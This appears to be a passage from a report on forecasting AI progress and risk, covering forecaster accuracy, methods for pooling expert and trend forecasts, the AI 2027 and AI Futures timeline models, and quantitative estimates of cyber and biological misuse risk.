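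Prieto found the same split in the Metaculus questions. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators. Overall, the forecasts had no detectable bias. But some of the indicators had little to do with AI. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

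Revenue is the big exception. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but correcting it would have closed only part of the gap, since revenue grew almost fivefold in a year and many of them had assumed it would double or triple. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast revenue of only $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

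A customer can start paying for AI within days, but output across an economy usually rises only after firms reorganise their work. That may be why revenue has followed capabilities more closely than jobs or economic growth have. However, AI companies are the first users of their own systems, so for a government worried about automated AI research, the underestimates of capability are more relevant than the accurate forecasts of little change in the labour market.

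Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have had a mixed record. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these forecasts was 0.26, about the same as for someone who answered 50% each time. Many of those who doubted the third increase did not expect AI to meaningfully help people with only basic training, which it now seems able to do.

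### How many tests there have been

These results are not fully independent, because the same general improvement in AI models raises scores in mathematics, coding and computer use. A forecaster who underestimates that improvement will underestimate all of those scores. Epoch AI notes that performance on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlates quite closely with performance on the three other benchmarks in its table.

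If the four AI results in the first table were independent, the XPT superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities a chance of 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of 65. But if a single cause produced all four, the chance of seeing them together could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The factor would then be less than four. The true factor is probably somewhere between, so the government has a good reason to prefer experts on AI benchmarks, but the evidence is much weaker than four independent results would provide.

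Todd's 18 months have a similar weakness. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would look skilful over that period. A July 2021 analysis cited by Prieto scored 64 earlier AI questions on Metaculus and found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, expecting progress too soon. If progress slows, today's most accurate forecasters could become the least accurate, so it would be a mistake to move every expert forecast earlier by a fixed number of years.

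### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of catastrophe or extinction by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate quarter. A government therefore can't use these accuracy scores to choose between high and low forecasts of the danger from AI.

One explanation is that the two kinds of forecast need different skills. Another is that 38 questions were too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, especially as the average scores of the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The score also combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so someone who was right about AI and wrong about everything else would have looked mediocre. Nobody can therefore use these scores to pick the most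 credible risk estimate, though the result doesn't show that knowledge of AI is useless for judging its risks.

Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. This makes sense, because people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmark progress brings AGI closer, so accurate benchmark forecasts would not show which of them is right.

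Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead. Questions about whether AI systems can choose productive research directions would do more to settle the dispute between people like Lifland and Erdil than more questions about mathematics scores. The next XPT questions can't be scored until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

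## Methods for combining judgement and trends

A government can't wait until 2030 to learn which forecasters were right, so it has to combine forecasts that disagree. Suppose a model that extends capability trends gives a 65% chance that AI systems will do all of a leading company's AI research by the end of 2028, and a panel of experts gives 15%. Pooling combines such forecasts into a single probability using a stated rule. In this case, whether the experts answered a useful question matters more than the weight given to each source, which matters more than the choice of rule.

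### Weighted averages

The linear pool is an ordinary weighted average:

P = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Here p₁ is the trend model's probability, p₂ is the panel's, and w is the weight on the trend. Equal weights give 40%.

Forecasters can also average the odds, which are p/(1 − p). A probability of 65% is odds of 1.86, and 15% is odds of 0.18. The geometric mean of odds is

O = o₁^w × o₂^(1 − w)

With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of 1.86 × 0.18, or 0.57, which O/(1 + O) converts to a probability of 36%. Statisticians call this method logarithmic pooling because it averages the logarithms of the odds.

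| Weight on the trend | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 40% | 36% |
| 70% | 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 60% | 59% |

Raising the trend's weight from 50% to 70% adds 10 to 12 points to the combined forecast, while switching pooling rules changes it by at most four. The rules differ much more when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of pooling 0.1% with 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, while the linear pool gives 25%. If any expert answers exactly 0%, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

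Unlike the linear pool, the geometric mean gives the same result whether the government updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the government learns something that is three times as likely if full automation is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 63% whether the government triples each source's odds before pooling or triples the pooled odds afterwards. The linear pool gives 60% if the government updates before pooling and 67% if it updates afterwards.

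Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct if each number describes a different case and only one case applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of a yes answer if it means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the correct probability is 55%. The geometric mean is correct if both sources repeat the same evidence, or if both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. The trend model and the panel don't exactly meet any of these conditions.

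Tammet and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights, both rules always give probabilities on the same side of 50%. A government that acts only on probabilities above 50% therefore doesn't need to choose between them. A government with a threshold of 38% would act on the linear pool's result but not on the geometric mean's.

### Extremising

Both averages are often too cautious when forecasters know different things. Suppose two doctors start from 50% and each reach 70% after a different, independent test. Either average is still 70%, but the two tests together are stronger evidence than one. Multiplying the odds gives the correct answer, 84%.

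Extremising is a rough way of making this correction when nobody knows exactly how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. It multiplies the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. With two forecasters, a γ of 2 is the same as multiplying their odds. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters hold different information, slight extremising is more likely to help than to hurt. For forecasts of quantities, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that a suitable fixed amount of extremising beats plain averaging.

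In the government's case, a γ of 1.5 moves the forecast from 36% to 30%, and a γ of 2 moves it to 25%. But pushing away from 50% assumes that someone with no evidence would have said 50%. If π is the probability that both sources started from, the formula for independent evidence is

O = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

With a starting probability of 20%, the combined forecast is 57%, because going from 20% to 65% takes stronger evidence than going from 20% to 15%. The same two forecasts can therefore give 25% or 57%, depending on the starting probability, which nobody measured. Extremising makes more sense for a large panel whose members have different information, especially if the organiser can tune γ on resolved questions.

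### Performance weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Model sets the weights by testing the experts. They first answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each one they usually give a median and a range with a 5% chance of the truth lying below it and a 5% chance above. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes how the model turns the answers into weights. It counts how often the truth falls into each of the four intervals and calculates

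T = 2N × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ/pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in interval k, and pₖ is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the organiser combines the other experts' forecasts in a linear pool.

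Suppose there are 20 seed questions, so the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The first expert gets 2, 8, 9 and 1. The second gets 4, 6, 6 and 4, which means that eight true answers fell outside this expert's ranges, when only two should have. The first expert's calibration score is 0.83 and the second's is 0.006. Even if the overconfident second expert's ranges are twice as informative, the first expert gets about 70 times as much weight.

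Such large differences need good evidence. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, notes that more seed questions give better estimates of the experts' quality. But Calleo points out that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent, when their outcomes often share a cause. One surprise can then make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

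This problem would be severe for AI benchmarks, because their scores tend to rise together. An expert who misjudged how quickly one new training method would spread could get 20 benchmark questions wrong for that reason alone. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't help much. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions.

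There is also less evidence for performance weights than there seems to be. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises a test in which Cooke and Louis Goossens compared these weights with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. They scored all three methods using the same questions and formula they had used to set the performance weights. This favours Cooke's method and doesn't show how well it works on new questions.

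A government could test a trend model the same way it tests its experts, since an extrapolation also produces ranges for next year's benchmark scores. Weighting the model and the experts by their results would help with forecasts of benchmarks. But those weights may be of little use in forecasting automated research, and the XPT found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe.

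### The trend as the default

The government can learn more from the panel by asking it something else. It can take the trend as the default, then ask how likely the trend is to break before the end of 2028 and what would happen if it did. The forecast is

P = (1 − b) × p₁ + b × p₃

where b is the probability of a break and p₃ is the probability of full automation after one. The trend model's 65% now applies only if the trend holds. Suppose the experts see a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, perhaps because companies run short of chips or electricity, and a 10% chance of full automation by 2028 if that happens. The forecast is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 10%, or 48.5%.

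Progress can also outpace the trend. If the experts see a 10% chance of a sudden speed-up, after which full automation by 2028 is 95% likely, the trend's share falls to 60% and the forecast rises to 51.5%.

The panel's original answer of 15% seems inconsistent with these numbers. If full automation has a 65% chance when the trend holds and a 10% chance when it slows, an overall probability of 15% requires a 91% chance of a slowdown. Experts who think a slowdown is 30% likely can't also give full automation a 15% chance unless they reject the 65%. They may well reject it, for instance because they don't think longer time horizons lead to automated research. The government would then know that the dispute is about what the trend measures rather than whether it will continue, which it couldn't learn from an average of 65% and 15%.

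Experts are also better placed to judge whether a trend might break than to extend it. They may know about chip orders, power supplies or a training method that is producing smaller gains. They have been much worse at compounding growth, as LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon showed. Forecasters can therefore ask experts about breaks and use the model to calculate growth.

New data can also change the forecast through Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability according to how likely the evidence was under each possibility. Suppose the next measurement falls well below the trend line, and such a result is four times as likely after a slowdown as without one. In the simpler case without a speed-up, the probability of a slowdown rises from 30% to 63%, and the forecast of full automation falls to 30%.

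Expert estimates of b are the least reliable part of this method, since few experts have practised forecasting breaks in AI progress. The historical record gives a rough starting point. The time horizon trend has clearly changed pace once in about seven years, when it sped up. If changes come at random at that rate, the chance of another within two years is about 25%. One event is weak evidence, but an expert who says 5% or 90% should be able to explain why their estimate is so far from that figure.

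### Counting the trend twice

AI experts have already seen the trend, so their 15% estimate partly reflects it. Suppose three experts each start at 20%, see the same chart and move to 50%, which quadruples their odds. Someone who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds by 64 and get 94%, although the right answer is still 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of several medical tests for the same disease. If one test's false positives tend to coincide with another's, a patient who treats the results as independent will update too far.

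If the panel had made perfect use of the trend, the government should accept the panel's 15% and ignore the trend model. Adding the trend again helps only if the experts gave it too little weight. LEAP's forecasts suggest that experts often give trends too little weight, but nobody knows how large the correction should be for a different panel and question.

Asking experts only about breaks in the trend reduces the overlap between their judgement and the trend data but doesn't remove it. An expert who expects a speed-up because the trend has been steeper since 2024 is repeating evidence that a model fitted to recent data already includes. The organiser should ask experts for their reasons and count only those that the trend doesn't already reflect.

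### Biological anchors

Judgement can also enter a forecast through a model's parameters. The forecast may then look like an extrapolation even though the predicted date depends largely on somebody's opinion.

The best-known early example is the "biological anchors" model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, which forecast when AI would have at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood and all the computation evolution needed to produce human brains. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, allowing for cheaper hardware, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. She took the probability of having the technology by a given year to be the probability that a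 developer could afford the required computation by then. Her median was about 2050.

Cotra's earlier model combined data on past hardware prices and spending with anchors, which were comparisons that no experiment had tested. The anchors differed by many orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each one. Forecasters can now measure capabilities directly, and the model is mainly of historical interest. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts instead from METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic. If that acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

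Running a similar model with forecasters' own assumptions can produce a probability far from the one they give when asked directly. In 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach model, which estimates the required computation from how AI performance has improved with scale. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model with the XPT participants' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress. The resulting chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly, the superforecasters had given 3.75% and the experts 16%.

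The two answers needn't contradict each other. The participants supplied only some of the inputs, and the direct question defined transformative AI by world economic growth of more than 15% in a year. They may also have doubted that enough computation would produce such growth. It would be better to ask the superforecasters which part of the model they reject than to average 53% and 3.75%.

### The *AI 2027* model and its critics

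The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 relied on METR's time horizons. Its forecasters each chose the horizon that would mark a superhuman coder, a system that does human engineers' work much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. They gave about 40% probability each to exponential growth and to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

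The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, attacked this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the time for an infinite number of doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity in under four years from any starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The forecasters also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was among the most important numbers in the model.

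Titotal's broader objection was that the data couldn't justify such a specific model. The critique includes six curves that arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible reason for ignoring certain points. The dates these curves imply for a superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. Titotal concluded that people should prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. Lifland's updated version also treated the 10% as uncertain. But they defended including factors for which they had little data, because leaving out AI's effect on AI research amounts to guessing that the effect is zero. They still thought their model was the least bad one available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must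 match past data, and argues that titotal was too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique. Its writer had already set the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero when trying out the code.

Measurements since then slightly favour the plain exponential. Counting from April 2025, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives an 80% horizon of about 4.7 hours in November 2026, while the superexponential curve gives about nine hours. The actual 80% horizon is probably 4.5 to 7 hours, but that estimate is too rough to rule out the superexponential curve. METR's original seven-month doubling time would have given only 1.6 hours. Titotal was right that the superexponential curve had little support, but growth has still been faster than the long-run trend, as the forecasters expected.

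### The AI Futures Model

The same group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, at the end of 2025. It simulates a feedback loop in which computing power and research labour improve AI systems, and better systems speed up further improvement by taking over coding and then the choice of experiments. The group runs the model thousands of times with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

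METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an eight-parameter alternative to a model with 33 parameters. In the larger model, the parameter that controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier could alone move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model assumes that people are the bottleneck and that each person works only on what AI can't do. If AI has automated a share f of the tasks, human work therefore speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when half the tasks are automated and 100 when 99% are. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

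Fewer parameters make the assumptions easier to inspect, but METR still describes their values as "basically educated guesses". Testing the model against past data probably isn't feasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Model had three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding. Each extrapolated a different trend: the time horizon, the revenue of AI companies, or "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The table shows some of Daniel Kokotajlo's choices, which he and his co-authors reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

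| Input | Evidence | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Current coding uplift | 1.04 to 1.2 times in a METR study, 4 times in an Anthropic staff survey | 2 times |
| Doubling time of uplift minus one | About 3.5 months, from Anthropic surveys with an adjustment | 5 months |
| Uplift when AI automates all coding | No measurement; the full model gives 32 times | 20 times |
| Doubling time of the time horizon (April) | METR's measurements | 4 months, previously 5.5 |
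| 80% horizon needed to automate coding (April) | No measurement | 1 year, previously 3 |
| Weights on the three methods | None | Each author chose their own |

The group also published a simple version of the uplift method. If u₀ is the current uplift, u₁ is the uplift at full automation and d is the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((u₁ − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians give 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028. Replacing his first two numbers with the Anthropic figures of 4 times and 3.5 months gives nine months, or mid-2027. The one-year difference comes from his judgement of the evidence, not from the trend. He had reasons for the slower numbers. Staff surveys probably overstate the uplift, and METR thought its own study understated it.

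The forecasters applied judgement again to the results. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model, as he had with the *AI 2027* version. Brendan Halstead thought his model's 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output, partly because all three methods had given him similar dates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three methods and the same improvement in AI raises time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had also chosen a five-month doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, so averaging his forecast with theirs would count their opinions twice.

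### An event the model had nearly ruled out

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated that METR's estimate for Anthropic implied a speed-up of 1.7 times, and kept only the model's simulated futures that matched this figure. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that would make human AI researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, because this implied slower growth than in most of the matching futures.

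Filtering the runs is a valid way to update on evidence if the model is sound. But a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against it. Suppose a reader had been 80% confident in the August version, and thought a speed-up of 1.7 times had a 30% chance if that version was wrong. After the METR report, the reader's confidence should fall to about 35%, so the filtered runs would come from a model that is probably wrong. The model's authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion about what it was.

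They also used two extrapolations alongside the filtered runs. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research skill gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the parameters. Extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. All the authors moved their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. As recently as January, Lifland's median for automated coding, an easier milestone, had been early 2032. Such a large change in ten months shows that the model's earlier dates should have had a much wider range, and the new ones may need one too.

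In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it is only possible. He also thinks many of them were reacting to evidence they should have used months earlier.

### From faster research to superintelligence

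Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would surpass top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only how fast AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI will automate AI research. They think progress will then slow for reasons unrelated to METR's findings, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI.

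The forecast is a product of two probabilities:

P(superintelligence soon) = P(automated research soon) × P(superintelligence follows quickly)

Suppose METR's report raises the first factor from 20% to 60%. Someone who puts the second at 50% should raise the overall forecast from 10% to 30%, and a sceptic who puts it at 10% should go from 2% to 6%. Both forecasts triple, so the report matters to the sceptic too, but the first person's forecast is still five times the sceptic's. A government that sees only the 35–65% can't tell how much of it depends on the second factor, which has no trend to extend.

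Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, raising Anthropic's experimental computing power to twice its trend level would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work could account for the acceleration. But in the same model, a company with that speed-up would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI, which he finds implausible.

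He prefers an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would trade 40% of the team's staff for the newest AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the alternative was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. His point about computing power is harder to answer from outside Anthropic, because METR did not rule out computing power as an important cause.

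### How much weight each source should get

A forecaster who treats the trend as the default should give it less weight for later dates. If the pace changes at random about once every seven years, the chance that it stays the same is 87% over one year, 49% over five and 24% over ten. The trend should therefore dominate a forecast for the end of 2027 and count for much less in one for 2036. The faster pace since 2024 has lasted less than three years, so a forecaster who extrapolates only from that period should trust the result for a shorter time.

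The trend also deserves more weight when the measured tasks resemble the event in question and scores aren't close to the test's maximum. Extending the time-horizon trend by a year is reasonable if the question is whether AI will complete longer software projects. It is much less informative about whether AI will choose good research directions over the same year.

Experts deserve more weight when they know of a specific fact that the trend doesn't reflect, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and can say roughly when it will take effect and how large the effect will be. A chip shortage that suppliers have already announced would qualify, but the general observation that fast growth usually slows down would not. Private information should count for more if somebody without a stake in the company can check it, as METR did at Anthropic.

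The opinions of company researchers are useful even without such checks, but not decisive. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave them a little weight in April, because if nobody inside the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But company researchers have no special knowledge of whether superintelligence would quickly follow automated AI research. The government should also ask people in other fields, such as biologists and engineers, who know how long it takes to run experiments and collect data there, because the delays Tadepalli describes would occur in their work.

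## Estimating harm, and why experts disagree about it

Even an accurate forecast of when AI will automate AI research leaves open how much harm would follow. Forecasters have no trend linking capability to catastrophe. For a capability to cause a disaster, somebody has to misuse it or lose control of it, the safeguards have to fail, and the damage has to spread before anyone can stop it. Researchers measure the capability every few months, but they have few or no observations of most of the later steps.

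Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a formula that makes the difficulty easy to see:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

A capability trend helps estimate only the first factor. If the trend raises the estimate of that factor from 50% to 100%, the estimated risk doubles. Estimates of the other two factors could each easily be ten times too high or too low, and better capability measurements wouldn't correct them.

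### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Murray and his co-authors, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, try to estimate the missing factors one at a time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method, such as a moderately skilled criminal group that uses ransomware against small businesses. The expected damage per year is

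N × a × s × D

where N is the number of groups that try such attacks, a is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. The researchers first estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Experts then say how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

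Suppose 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $253 million, although no single change looks dramatic. An estimate that included only the higher success rate would miss most of the increase.

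Getting the estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, because s is the product of several steps, and the researchers chose five levels of AI capability. So each expert had to make as many as 50 estimates and then revise them under the IDEA protocol. Even the figures for the world without AI are uncertain, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep attacks secret.

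### How errors multiply

Multiplication magnifies mistakes in the same way. If every factor in the example is 50% too high, the result is five times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, and the four errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low at the same level of confidence, which gives a range from about $6 million to $450 million. If the errors share a cause, such as a general overestimate of what AI can do, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

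Estimates for long chains of steps are just as sensitive to small errors. An attacker with a 90% chance at each of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time, but with an 80% chance at each step, only 11% of the time. An error of ten percentage points, which would matter little for a single step, changes the overall estimate about threefold when it is repeated across all ten.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success at each step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. For total damage, a few very high possibilities pulled the average above the middle half of the results. A government that planned for the typical outcome would therefore prepare for much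 less damage than one that planned for the average.

AI has improved since the study, so its most uncertain estimates are now the most relevant. The study's "state of the art" system solved 55% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, but by the end of 2025 the best score had reached 82%. For attackers using today's AI, the better guide is probably the experts' estimate for a system that solves every task, though no such system existed when they made it.

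Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that specific numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree. This seems realistic, because two people whose estimates of total damage differ tenfold can compare their answers and might find that they agree on everything except how many new criminals AI would attract.

### Language models as stand-in experts

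The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario, one of nine. For the others, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five imaginary experts with different specialities. They also had the model estimate the ransomware scenario so they could compare it with the humans. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

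The stand-ins also made logical mistakes. They sometimes predicted a smaller increase in risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though it could also solve all the easier ones. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, one of which was espionage by states. That estimate is poor evidence that AI makes spies less dangerous, because the researchers attribute both reductions partly to the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so produced a lower average.

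In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models to simulate panels of experts and tested them on questions with known answers. They gave the panels most of the results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked for the missing ones. With the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the average of the other results. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies. They differed most on distant forecasts and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain.

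Data already exist for benchmark scores, but not for the rest of the problem. There, a simulated panel's agreement with human experts is weak support for its estimates, because nobody knows whether the humans were right and the language models have learned from much the same literature. Simulated panels may be more useful for finding faults in a question. Lorenz and Fritz traced a persistent gap between the human and simulated panels on the ransomware scenario to an ambiguous instruction, then clarified it and ran the simulated panel again, which few organisers could do with human experts.

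### A forecast about biological risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if they assumed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025.

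The risk may still be below 1.5%, because people who expected this result after 2030 may have pictured AI that was also much more capable in other ways. When it came early, they could reasonably decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought. A later survey suggests that something like this happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters after o3 had matched the virologists. They report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel was different and the definition slightly broader, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a fivefold increase. It will be hard to tell from experience which figure is better, because even thirty years without such an epidemic would be likely under both.

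The experts in the 2025 study also expected safeguards to make a large difference. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A government could therefore accept the experts' view of AI's capabilities and still face a risk close to their baseline estimate.

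### What happened in the laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI that does well on biology questions also helps beginners with practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half could use only the internet and half could also use leading AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

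These percentages represent four people and five people, too few to rule out that AI had more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. Participants with AI did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This study was smaller and only partly randomised. AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so some of the novices' difficulty was in getting good answers from the models. Evidently, a model can outscore virologists on a written test and still not make a beginner competent in a laboratory.

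In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. New trials could therefore find a larger effect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one such laboratory procedure as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. However, in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the people who helped run such a trial warns that nobody yet knows whether these studies overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

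The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had predicted the results of Hong's trial in advance:

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
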